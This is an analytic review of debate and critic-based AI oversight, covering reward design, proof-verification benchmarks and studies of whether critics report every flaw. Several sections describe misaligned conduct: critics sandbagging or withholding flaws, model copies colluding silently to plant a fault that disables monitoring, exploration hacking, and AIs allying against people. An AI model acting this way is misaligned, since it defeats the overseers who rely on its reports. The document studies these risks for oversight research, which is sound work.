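These results all assume that each model tries to win. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models when both seemed honest, but rejected the idea because the models could collude by telling lies that fit together. They also suggested using the same weights for both sides, as Kenton and colleagues later did, so that neither would be too strong for the other. A zero-sum reward removes the benefit of cooperating only for models that are trying to earn the reward.

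Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show to argue that a model trained through debate is safe. They argue that debate could cap the share of bad outputs, provided that the model does not deliberately underperform during training. They are concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. One of their examples is a debater that never uses certain good counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them. A critic that did this would be withholding flaws. They list some ideas for ruling out exploration hacking, but say that they do not yet know how to do it reliably.

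Brown-Cohen and Kenton state the same assumption explicitly. Even in theory, they write, debate gives an accurate signal only if both models are trying as hard as they can to win. If developers use debate to check models that may already be somewhat misaligned, the models "could easily collude in the debate to fool the judge". They see debate training as different because it starts with models that are not misaligned enough to collude, and tries to train them in a way that "locally precludes collusion". They therefore recommend training models to debate before running occasional full debates during deployment to catch bad behaviour.

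The post doesn't explain "locally", but the reasoning is probably that training corrects small lapses. If a critic starts to go easy on the generator in some attempts, those attempts earn less reward than the ones in which it attacks, so training makes attacks more likely. This works only while the critic still attacks some of the time, because otherwise training has no successful attacks to reinforce.

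## The view that a critic may side with the model it checks

A critic is often a copy of the generator, another version of it or a closely related model. Such a critic could approve bad work for four reasons, only two of which involve a motive.

### Four reasons to pass bad work

In the circle proof, step 9 assumes without argument that a shortest curve exists. If training left the generator with a tendency to skip existence proofs, a critic that is a copy of it has the same tendency and won't detect the gap. A critic may also be lenient towards work like its own, detecting the gap but treating it as a harmless omission because the argument is close to the one it would have produced.

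The other two reasons, sandbagging and collusion, require a motive. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. A sandbagging critic detects the gap but doesn't report it, for example to hide how much mathematics it knows from developers who might restrict a more capable model. It would do this regardless of who wrote the proof. In collusion, the critic leaves the gap out so that the generator's flawed work gets through.

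| Reason | Does the critic detect the flaw? | When would it report the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | No | Only after further training or help |
| Leniency | Yes, but it plays the flaw down | When the work doesn't resemble its own |
| Sandbagging | Yes | When doing well no longer costs it anything |
| Collusion | Yes | When the generator's success doesn't serve its aims |

If a critic catches more flaws in the work of another company's model than in that of a related model, the cause could be leniency, collusion, or a blind spot for mistakes the other company's model doesn't make. Planting the same flaw in both models' work would rule out the blind spot, but not leniency or collusion.

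The judge can also share the critic's blind spots. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a strong model's critiques help a weaker judge assess code, logic puzzles and mathematics. Each critic and judge came from the same model family, and the researchers warn that the two models' failures may be highly correlated. A commenter pointed out that models from the same family might also understand each other's arguments better, which would help the judge. Elasky and colleagues thought the shared failures were more likely to matter, but had not yet tested critics from other families.

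### What silence costs the critic

Whether a critic has a reason to withhold a flaw depends partly on how it is rewarded. In the debates that Kenton and colleagues used for training, the generator's reward is r, the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If the critic detects a real flaw in an answer the judge is inclined to accept, it can increase its reward by persuading the judge that the flaw is real.

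| Critic's choice | Generator's reward (r) | Critic's reward (1 − r) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Reports the flaw | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The critic loses 0.5 by staying silent. In general, it loses however much its report would have lowered r, so it loses nothing by leaving out a flaw that the judge wouldn't understand.

There is a complication when one model plays both roles, as it did in these experiments. The two rewards add up to 1 in every debate. If training credited the model with the total, a debate in which the critic exposed the flaw would earn exactly as much as one in which it didn't, and nothing would push the model to report flaws. The pressure has to come from crediting each role separately, which Kenton and colleagues do as follows:

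1. They pick one turn of the debate at random, say the critic's.
2. The model writes the earlier turns once, so the solution under review stays fixed.
3. It then writes several alternative critiques of that solution, and each one goes on to a verdict.
4. Training adjusts the model using only the text of those critiques and the critic's reward for each.

If two of four critiques report the flaw and earn 0.75 each, while the other two omit it and earn 0.25 each, the average is 0.5. Training can then make critiques that report the flaw more likely and those that omit it less likely, without using the generator's loss.

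This pressure was strong in practice. One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. Late in training it rarely did, whichever instructions it had. Kenton and colleagues also ran debates in which they told the generator to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. At first the critic frequently missed blatant errors or accepted plainly flawed mathematics. The two models didn't need to coordinate, since each had been told to mislead. With training, the generator began to ignore its instruction and solve the problems correctly. The critic remained dishonest, and with a weak judge it kept inventing errors.

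So a reward for winning can overcome an instruction to mislead, at least for the generator. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A model that has learned to pursue a particular outcome might be harder to influence than one following an instruction in its prompt.

### How paying for agreement produces silence

A critic that earns 1 − r also gains by attacking correct work, so developers have a reason to reward it for agreeing. Rewarding agreement can cause problems even if the critic is only optimizing for reward in the current round.

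Suppose the critic may declare a draw, which gives both sides 0.5. It detects a real flaw that is hard to explain, and predicts that reporting it would lower r from 0.9 to 0.6. Without the draw option, the critic would report the flaw, because reporting scores 0.4 and silence scores 0.1. A draw scores higher than either, so training would teach the critic to declare one instead. The flaws it withheld would tend to be the subtle ones, for which people most need a critic.

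When Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary experiments, the results were no better than those from training without a critic, and sometimes worse. They don't say whether silence was the cause. In one of their prompts, they go to the other extreme and tell a critic that can't find an error not to suggest that the solution is correct, because the critic may have missed something. The critic should instead direct the judge to the part that most needs checking.

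Elasky and colleagues let their critic choose whether to agree with the model it checks, and they describe a reward scheme for training such a critic. When the two disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong and get no reward if they are right. A critic that detects a flaw then has no reason to endorse the work. But someone must establish that both are wrong, and a judge without ground truth will have heard no objection when the two agree.

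They also abandoned a format in which two models each proposed an answer and each was rewarded only for the quality of its own, so neither had any incentive to engage with the other's work. An observer might have mistaken this lack of engagement for collusion, but it follows from the reward rule.

### Aims beyond the round

A loss of 0.5 for staying silent deters a critic that cares only about its reward in this round, but it may not deter one that also cares what happens to the flawed work afterwards. If the critic values getting the work accepted at 2, on the same scale as its reward, it does better by staying silent and losing the 0.5.

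Ajeya Cotra argues in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) that training could produce a model with aims like that. Her imaginary model, Alex, learns from human feedback on many kinds of task and understands that it is in training. The people rating it have biases and gaps in their knowledge, so it sometimes gets more reward by telling them what they want to hear. Cotra calls the most rewarded strategy "playing the training game", which means doing whatever scores well, including looking honest, and departing from what people intended whenever that scores higher.

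A model's score doesn't show why it tries to score well. One model might aim to get reward for its own sake, another to help people, and a third to do something its developers never thought of. If all three understand their situation, they can behave identically during training, so training doesn't select among their aims. A model with a lasting aim has an extra reason to score well, because developers are more likely to build further models like it if it does.

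By this argument, a critic would have a good record, because it would earn reward by reporting flaws in ordinary work. It would hide a flaw only in the rare case where letting the work through served its aim enough to outweigh the lost reward. Penalizing the cases that developers catch might not help much, because Cotra expects the model to learn to avoid misbehaviour that people could discover later, but still misbehave when they couldn't.

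Developers could also retroactively lower a critic's reward when a flaw it withheld is discovered months later. This makes withholding flaws riskier, but it also trains the critic to care about events that far ahead. In a comment on the essay, Carl Shulman suggests that an AI trained this way might worry that if other AIs seized control without its help, they would punish it by lowering its past rewards. By that reasoning, even a critic that cares only about its recorded reward could have reason to side with a generator it expects to seize control.

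Cotra says the story is simplified. It assumes a company races ahead with only the most obvious precautions, and it is about one model and its many copies. She says little about critics, though a footnote mentions training copies to point out each other's lies. She calls this an important family of strategies but thinks all of them would need significant caution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton have the same worry about debate.

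### Collusion without a message

People who collude usually have to communicate, which gives investigators something to find. Copies of one model might not need to. Take a generator that wants less human monitoring of AI systems and is writing code for a company's servers. It could proceed like this:

1. It considers hiding a fault that switches off some of the monitoring, and asks how the critic would respond.
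2. The critic is a copy, so the generator can answer by working out what it would do itself on reading such code. It concludes that it would stay silent, and it plants the fault.
3. The critic finds the fault and recognises it as one that it would have planted for the same purpose.
4. The critic approves the code and gives up 0.5 of reward.

The code itself is all that passes between them, and the critic had to read that anyway.

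A critic that predicts the fault perfectly can still report it and collect the reward. Collusion also requires the two copies to have the same goal, which sharing weights doesn't guarantee. If each copy pursues its own reward, they compete, because the critic gains what the generator loses. But they have a reason to cooperate if both aim to reduce monitoring, because the fault serves that aim whichever copy planted it.

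Copies whose aims differ slightly might still cooperate if each treats their choices as linked. A copy might reason that the others think the same way and will make the same decision. Choosing to report a fault would then amount to choosing that all copies report such faults, and no plan that relied on hiding them would succeed. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational, and training may or may not lead a model to adopt it.

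Collusion is also fragile in some respects, because the critic works from a different prompt, and copies of a model given different text don't always reach the same conclusion. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, each side's private reasoning was hidden from the other. If a generator wrongly expects the critic to cooperate, the critic can easily win against it.

### Drexler's case that collusion is avoidable

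In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Eric Drexler argues that developers can readily prevent collusion, even among superintelligent systems that nobody trusts, an argument he first made in a 2019 report. He proposes dividing large tasks among many systems. Some would compete to propose plans and others to find problems in them. People would then choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, and separate systems would monitor the results.

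Drexler lists conditions that make collusion harder. Debate between two copies of one model meets only some of them:

| Drexler's condition | Generator and critic with the same weights |
|---|---|
| Many systems have to take part | Two systems are enough |
| A single defector ruins the plan | The critic could ruin it, but it is the only one who could |
| The systems have different histories and opposing objectives | Their rewards are opposed, but their training is the same |
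| Information flows through few, narrow channels | The critic reads the generator's whole visible answer |
| Each decision is a single move, with little chance to observe the others | Each debate starts afresh, though training runs through many of them |
| The systems lack shared knowledge of their situation | The prompts tell both that they are in a debate |

The number of critics matters because each one is another chance for somebody to report the flaw. Return to the critic for which acceptance of the flawed work is worth 2, and assume that silence still costs it 0.5. Other critics are now checking the same work, and each independently stays silent 80% of the time. With n of them, the critic's expected gain from staying silent is

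2 × 0.8ⁿ − 0.5.

With one other critic, this comes to 1.1, so staying silent is the better choice. With seven others, it falls to about −0.08, and the critic does slightly better by reporting. But if the others are copies that always make the same decision as this critic, it gains 1.5 from silence no matter how many there are.

Limiting a critic's memory makes a different kind of collusion harder, in which one model does the other a favour in exchange for one later. A critic that handles each piece of work separately, with no memory of earlier work, can't return a favour or punish a generator that broke a deal. This wouldn't stop collusion between copies that already share an aim, because they don't need favours in return.

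Drexler also argues that developers have practical reasons to build systems this way, because competing proposals and varied critics improve the answers, and using a fixed model for many separate problems gives stable results. However, Kenton and colleagues note that giving the generator and critic separate weights would double the memory needed for training, which can be a reason to share them.

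The question has become more pressing as companies plan to rely on AI for safety work. Introducing an interview with Cotra in February 2026, Robert Wiblin says that every major AI company plans to use powerful AI to work out how to make AI safe.

### Would systems with different aims cooperate?

Diversity helps only if different systems have reason to expose each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs with different aims would still ally against people. It also describes the opposing hope, which is that AIs that don't share people's aims probably don't share each other's either, so they have no loyalty to each other, and people get to choose the situations in which they meet.

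Two AIs with unrelated aims might still cooperate against people if each wants control of the world's resources. In a simple example, each AI values getting control at 1, and values the other getting control or being switched off by people at 0. If they cooperate against people and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5. If they expose each other and people switch them both off, each gets 0, so they would cooperate.

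The result changes only if their aims are directly opposed, so that each values the other's success at −1. The coin toss is then worth 0 to each, the same as being switched off, so neither has a reason to cooperate. A zero-sum reward creates this opposition only within the debate.

The calculation leaves out a third possibility, that people reward the AI that reports the other and keep it running. An AI should report if that outcome is worth more than 0.5 to it. With twenty systems the pact is harder to maintain, because each must trust nineteen others not to take the offer. The sceptical answer is that systems much more intelligent than people might predict each other well enough to sustain that trust, while people could not predict any of them. The systems might also doubt that people would keep their promise.

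Drexler argues that practical designs for preventing collusion exist, so an example of a design that fails doesn't refute him. But his case is for large, varied groups of systems, and it gives little reassurance about other designs, such as a debate between two copies of a model, which might still collude once they are capable enough. Variety may also be hard to get, since language models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

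Some of his conditions can still help when the critic is a copy. Developers can give the critic a single piece of work with no history, and can rerun old cases so that it doesn't know whether its verdict will have any effect. If only one case in five is real, the critic in the earlier example gives up 0.5 each time for an expected gain of 0.4, so it does better to report. This works only while the critic can't tell which cases are real. Cotra expects that to become harder to ensure as models learn things that people don't know. For example, if a model finds a security hole that it can recognise only because of its own discoveries, it can be fairly confident that no person planted the hole as a test.

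## Is a critique easier to judge than to write?

Researchers can test whether checking gets easier at each level without knowing a model's motives. Wen and colleagues, who proposed the recursive version of the idea, tested it with people checking people, people checking AI, and AI checking AI.

### People checking people

The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked full-time labelling data. The multiple-choice questions came in five sets of 64, covering school mathematics, Chinese reading, English reading, civil-service aptitude and visual puzzles. At the lowest level, a person answered a question and wrote out the reasoning. A first-level critic read two such answers, explained what was right or wrong with them, then chose an answer. A second-level critic read the two answers and two critiques of them, and a third-level critic also read two second-level critiques.

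In school mathematics, people answering on their own were right 66.3% of the time, first-level critics 82.5%, second-level critics 90.6% and third-level critics 93.8%. Accuracy also rose with each level in the other four sets, though of those only English reading had a third level. Critics usually took less time than people answering from scratch. In Chinese reading the average fell from about 18 minutes to 10, but in mathematics it stayed close to 15.

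Some of the gain comes from involving more people. A second-level critic can draw on four other people's work, so each verdict takes five pieces of work. Wen and colleagues therefore compared second-level critique with two kinds of voting that take the same effort. In one, five people answer independently and the majority wins; in the other, two people answer and three critics of those answers vote.

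| Questions | One answer | Vote of five answers | One critique | Vote of three critiques | One second-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Civil-service aptitude | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 58.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |

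In mathematics, the second-level critic beats a single answer by 24 points, but it beats five votes by only 9 and three voting critics by only 4. In visual puzzles, it beats five votes by 1.6 points, or one question out of 64. In Chinese reading, three voting critics do just as well. The second-level critics never do worse than the votes, but most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

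At least in mathematics, though, the second-level critics added some judgement of their own to the verdicts in front of them. They achieved 90.6%, whereas following the majority of the two answers and two critiques would have given 81.3%.

### People checking AI

For the next experiment, Wen and colleagues chose harder questions, from the end of the mathematics exam and from a test for English majors. People answered only 44% of the mathematics questions and 34% of the English questions correctly. Two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, one about ten times the size of the other, wrote answers, critiques of those answers, and critiques of the critiques. People then read this chain up to a certain level and chose an answer.

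| Questions and model | People alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI second-level critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People were right more often than the material they were judging in ten of twelve comparisons, by up to 8.6 points. For instance, the smaller model's mathematics answers were right 46% of the time, and the people who judged them were right 53% of the time. So people with little ability to answer the questions could still improve on a model's answers.

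But accuracy fell at the last level in three of the four rows. If these sets also had 64 questions, as the scores suggest, each loss is between one and three questions. That is too few to show that a third level does harm, but the results don't support the idea that accuracy keeps rising. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with a vote among the model's own answers, which was the harder test in the experiment with people.

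Wen and colleagues also left out every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, because critiques can't differ much on such questions. But an overseer most needs help with the questions a model always gets wrong, since every answer in the chain is then likely to be wrong.

### AI checking AI

When models did every step, critiques at any level did not reliably improve on the original answers. The gains were easier to see on questions where the model was right at least once in ten tries but less than 70% of the time. On competition mathematics, a mid-sized Qwen2.5 model's accuracy rose from 31.7% for its answers to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% at the three levels of critique. On questions about popular misconceptions, the first critique raised accuracy from 25.7% to 39.6%, but the second and third levels were slightly less accurate than the first.

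Wen and colleagues also sorted the results by what the first-level critic had in front of it:

| The two answers shown | Qwen2.5 critic right | Gemma 2 critic right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 98.4% | 64.3% |
| One right, one wrong | 55.5% | 42.3% |
| Both wrong | 1.1% | 13.6% |

When one answer was right, the Qwen critic did little better than chance at choosing it. When both were wrong, it almost never reached the right answer. Google's Gemma 2 did so more often, but it also abandoned the correct answer in over a third of the cases where both answers had been right. Higher levels of critique did not help when both inputs were wrong. Qwen still reached the right answer less than 2% of the time, and Gemma's rate fell to 4.8% and then 2.7%.

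These are small models from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. The weakness would still matter in a stronger model, because a chain of critiques is least useful if it works only when the right answer already appears near the bottom of the chain.

All three experiments also test something narrower than whether a critique is easier to judge than to write. Every critic answered the original multiple-choice question again, and a critique counted as correct if it ended on the right option, whatever its reasons. Nobody checked whether it found all the errors in the answers. When two answers disagree, the reader also knows that at least one is wrong, but a reader of a single proof or program has no such hint. No person or model in the chain was trying to mislead the next.

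### Rewarding a critic for real flaws

Developers also use critiques of critiques in training, to reward a critic for better reports. In an early example, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a "meta-judge" compared a model's own judgements, and training favoured the better ones. This needed no further human feedback, and the model's judgements came to agree more closely with those of people and of stronger models. However, such agreement is a fairly loose test of a critic, since two judges can prefer the same answer for different reasons.

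DeepSeekMath-V2, the proof-writing system by Shao and colleagues, grades the reported flaws themselves. Its critic, which they call a verifier, trains with the reward

R_format × R_score × R_meta.

R_format is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. R_score is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score for the proof and s is the mathematicians' score. Both scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete and rigorous. R_meta is the grade of 0, 0.5 or 1 that the second model, the meta-verifier, gives the analysis. The meta-verifier was trained on mathematicians' grades of other analyses. With R_meta included, the verifier can no longer earn the full reward with invented flaws. The table shows the rewards for a proof with two fatal gaps, which mathematicians scored 0. It assumes that the layout is correct and the meta-verifier follows its instructions.

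| The verifier's analysis | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores it 0 and reports both gaps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores it 0 and reports one gap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores it 0 and reports one gap and one invented flaw | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scores it 0 and reports only invented flaws | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores it 1 and reports nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The verifier now loses reward for inventing flaws, but it gains none for reporting the second gap. In the last row, the meta-verifier gives full marks to an analysis that overlooks both gaps, because its instructions require it to treat any analysis that finds no errors as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors". Only the mathematicians' score penalises the omission, and only when the omission changes the score.

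The verifier was trained to score well with the same meta-verifier that measured its improvement, so some of the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 could come from learning what the meta-verifier rewards rather than from inventing fewer flaws. A new round of grading by mathematicians would have distinguished between these explanations.

### Labels without mathematicians

As the generator improved, it produced proofs with subtler errors, and mathematicians took longer to score them. Shao and colleagues replaced them with an automatic procedure:

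1. The verifier analyses a new proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports flaws m times. The analysis stands if most of the checks confirm its findings.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis turns up a genuine flaw, the proof receives a 1. Any other proof goes to a mathematician or is left out.

This procedure supplied all the new labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

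The meta-verifier checks only analyses that report flaws, so an analysis that reports none counts as evidence of a good proof without being checked. Suppose the verifier never reports a certain kind of gap. All n analyses of a proof with that gap report no flaws, and the proof receives a 1. If a verifier in the next round reports the gap and scores the proof 0, its R_score is 0, so training would discourage it from reporting the flaws that earlier versions missed.

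The generator's reward has a similar weakness. Shao and colleagues found that when a model writes a proof and assesses it in one go, it tends to call the proof correct even when the verifier can easily find flaws. They therefore based 76% of the generator's reward on the verifier's score for the proof and 24% on the generator's self-assessment. This reward favors admitting a fatal flaw only if the verifier catches it. If the verifier does, a generator that admits the flaw gets 0.24 and one that claims success gets 0. If the verifier misses the flaw, admitting it gets 0.76 and claiming success gets 1.

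The system still wrote good proofs. Mathematicians who marked its best attempts found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and eleven of the twelve from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Its proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of its own checks. So the verifier was good enough to guide a search towards correct proofs, at least in competition mathematics.

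A meta-critique can penalise a critic for missing errors if it has an answer key. Kong and colleagues gave their meta-verifier the mathematicians' full analysis of each proof, so it could compare the errors a critic reported with the actual errors. It agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. A critic trained only on whether its verdicts were correct rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs in a test set. A critic also rewarded for sound reasons, as graded by the meta-verifier, rejected 72.1%. This method only works when somebody has already found the errors, so it can train a critic but can't check one on new work.

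### How well models check proofs in 2026

Recent benchmarks suggest that models are still unreliable at judging whole proofs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the eleven models that Kong and colleagues tested, rejected 55.8% of invalid proofs for sound reasons. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a much smaller test, in which GPT-5.4 correctly classified 16 of 21 research-level proofs when it judged each one as a whole.

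People don't fully agree about proofs either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts mark the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The experts agreed with each other better than any of 20 models agreed with them, but they gave the same mark only 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. A meta-critic has to decide how much a flaw matters, and the ground truth for that is somewhat uncertain.

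*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of these studies on this question because it separates finding an error from judging one. In its system, OSVerify, a "proposer" reads the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and lists possible errors in each. A "validator" then checks each proposed error separately against the full proof and classifies it as invented, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects a proof if the validator is sufficiently confident that at least one error is serious.

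They tested how well the open model gpt-oss-120b judges whole proofs and individual proposed errors in attempts at research-level problems. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on individual proposed errors.

This is the clearest sign so far that a specific criticism is easier to judge than the work it criticises. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the proposed errors may include many that are easy to dismiss, and another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which ones were really serious. The results for whole proofs avoid both problems, because the labels there come from people and the question is the same for each method. Nie and colleagues allowed each method to reject at most 5% of valid proofs and measured how many invalid ones it caught:

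| Proofs | Vote of 16 judgements on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Research level | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

OSVerify also does better than voting with the same amount of computing. When each method could process about 128,000 tokens (word fragments) per undergraduate-level proof, voting caught 41% of the invalid proofs and OSVerify caught 86%. Those figures overstate how well both methods work, because Nie and colleagues picked the cut-off for rejecting a proof after seeing the test results. When they chose the cut-off using a separate group of proofs, OSVerify still caught 45 of 58 invalid proofs and wrongly rejected 2 of 50 valid ones.

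That is a much larger advantage over voting than Wen and colleagues found. A likely reason is that their critics all answered the same question again, which is close to voting, while OSVerify's proposer and validator do different jobs. Part of the advantage also comes from the more thorough search rather than the second check.

On Hard2Verify, training the validator did not improve results. According to Nie and colleagues, the untrained validator had already reached the limit set by the proposer. About 15% of the invalid proofs still passed, and a better validator could catch few of them unless the proposer found more errors.

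Ordinary meta-critique, which reviews a finished report, has produced smaller gains. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used a model to label the steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong, and trained a smaller critic on the labels. They scored the critic from 0 to 100 on its accuracy with both correct and incorrect solutions. It scored 63.9 with labels from a single check and 66.6 with labels from a vote of 16 checks on the overall verdict. Adding a meta-critique to the vote raised the score to 66.9. Voting separately on each step did best, at 67.5. For a second version of the critic, which also wrote out its reasons, adding the meta-critique to the vote lowered the score from 65.0 to 63.7.

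So a second check is good at testing a specific allegation and is worth having when a critic raises many false ones. The evidence doesn't support the claim that each further level of checking makes oversight more accurate, and it provides no way to judge a report that alleges no problems.

### Running the critic again

If a second check can't add missing flaws, another option is to repeat the search for them. Huang and Yang do this in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025). Their system writes a proof, lists the proof's errors and revises it. An optional step deletes invented errors from the list, and the system accepts a proof only if it passes five checks in a row. They reason that repeated checks give the verifier another chance to catch an error it missed. The system solved five of the six Olympiad problems with each of three leading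 models. Huang and Yang had seldom seen the verifier miss a critical error, but they didn't measure how often it misses errors.

Their reasoning works if every flaw has some chance of detection in each run. If that chance is p and the runs are independent, the chance of finding a flaw in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent run has a 30% chance of finding a flaw (p = 0.3), eight runs will find it 94% of the time. But if the critic never reports 10% of flaws, repeated runs can find at most 90% of them. Adding critics that share a blind spot has the same kind of limit.

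Repeated runs also produce more false alarms. The last column below is based on the assumptions that each run has a 5% chance of inventing a serious flaw in a sound proof and that a single report is enough to reject the proof.

| Runs | Flaws found if all have a 30% chance | Flaws found if one in ten has no chance | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 5% |
| 8 | 94% | 85% | 34% |
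| 16 | 99.7% | 89.7% | 56% |
| 64 | Nearly 100% | 90% | 96% |

False alarms can make this rule unusable. When Nie and colleagues rejected a proof if any of 16 judgements went against it, they couldn't keep the share of valid proofs rejected below 10% on the undergraduate or research-level sets. Meta-critique can indirectly improve recall by removing invented flaws, which lets developers run more searches without rejecting good work.

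Repeated passes by the same critic are also far from independent. Kong and colleagues' trained critic rejected 77% of invalid proofs in a single pass. If each pass had independently had a 77% chance of rejecting each invalid proof, eight passes would have caught practically all of them. They caught 85%, and the critic accepted the other 15% or so all eight times. The share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81% with one pass to 79% with eight, which suggests that the critic mostly gave the same verdict each time.

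Nie and colleagues saw the same limit when they increased the number of votes on whole proofs from 16 to 64. The share of invalid proofs caught fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on the undergraduate set and stayed at 35.6% on the research-level set. More votes give a more precise estimate of how often the model would reject a proof, but they don't help catch invalid proofs that the model usually accepts.

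Changing how the critic searches can find flaws that repetition misses. One of Nie and colleagues' examples is a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. OSVerify reported a mistake in an early draft that human readers had missed, and that leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI had missed in twelve rounds of review.

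## Do critics report every flaw they can detect?

A critic that repeatedly accepts the same flawed proof may have missed the flaw or withheld it. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tried to tell these apart by comparing how well a model could recognize flawed work with how well it could explain the flaw to a person.

Their model summarised one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and wrote critiques of summaries. People then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. They found about 50% more flaws with the critiques. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that the writer had planted deliberately, which readers found 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques. The writers judged 71% of the flaws listed with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those listed without it, so readers weren't just accepting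 bad suggestions.

So the critiques were useful, but readers who had eight of them still missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

### Measuring the gap

Saunders and colleagues trained one model to do three jobs: generate an answer, discriminate (judge whether an answer contains any flaw) and critique (describe a flaw). Because the same model did all three, they expected that any flaw it could detect in one job would also be available to it in the others. To compare the jobs on one scale, they used them to choose answers:

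1. For generating, they took a single answer as it came.
2. For discriminating, the model wrote two answers and estimated how likely each was to contain a flaw. They kept the one with the lower estimate.
3. For critiquing, the model wrote two answers and one critique of each. A person rated how serious a flaw each critique had identified, counting an unhelpful critique as the least serious. They kept the answer with the less serious flaw.

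The gap between discriminating and critiquing is the measured difference in quality between the answers kept using each method.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Two answers are then both right a quarter of the time, both wrong a quarter of the time, and mixed the other half. The choice matters only for mixed pairs. If a method picks the right answer in a share p of those, the kept answer is right with probability

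1/4 + p/2.

| Method | Picks the right answer in mixed pairs | Kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Generating (no choice) | 50% | 50% |
| Critiquing | 70% | 60% |
| Discriminating | 90% | 70% |
| Perfect choice | 100% | 75% |

In this invented example, the gap is 10 percentage points. For some pairs, the model could identify the worse answer but did not produce a critique that led a person to the same choice.

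On summaries, discriminating beat critiquing by about the same margin across five models of increasing ability. Larger models wrote better critiques but were also better at discriminating. Among the artificial tasks, discriminating did better on the logic puzzle 3-SAT, while critiquing did better on addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of critiquing catching up.

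In the cases where critiquing did better, the model may have guessed at flaws it had not detected. The method checks whether each critique is valid, so a correct guess gets credit. Discriminating gets no such help, so the comparison may understate how much the critiques leave out.

Some of the gap on summaries came from allowing only one critique per answer. When people saw eight critiques of each answer, they chose better answers, though apparently still not as good as those the model chose by discriminating. More critiques don't always cover more flaws. In one example, the model gave a summary a 51% chance of being flawed and wrote eight critiques of it. Five were distinct, but all five were about the same misspelling of "principles".

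### Three explanations

OpenAI writes of these results that models know about some problems they "can't or don't articulate". These two cases need different remedies. If a model can articulate a flaw but doesn't, it could be that training gave it no reason to report the flaw, or that it withheld the flaw on purpose.

A model might be unable to explain a flaw because it has only a hunch. Saunders and colleagues suggest that their model might have recognised a summary's author from the writing style and guessed that this person tended to make mistakes. It could then rate the summary correctly without detecting any particular flaw, so it would not be withholding one.

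A model can fail to point out a flaw even when the flaw is easy to describe. In 3-SAT, the model has to set variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, and a critique only has to name a condition that fails. The model was still better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than at critiquing them, probably because it could sometimes tell that a solution was wrong without locating the failed condition.

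Training may also not have rewarded the model for reporting what it detected. Saunders and colleagues trained their model to imitate critiques written by people, which teaches it to write a typical critique rather than report the most serious flaw or every flaw. *Critique-RL* (2025) treats detecting errors and giving useful feedback as separate skills and trains them in two stages. In one of its examples, the critic could detect an error after the first stage, but it did not make a suggestion that led another model to correct the answer until after the second. A critic may similarly learn to classify work accurately before it learns to persuade a judge.

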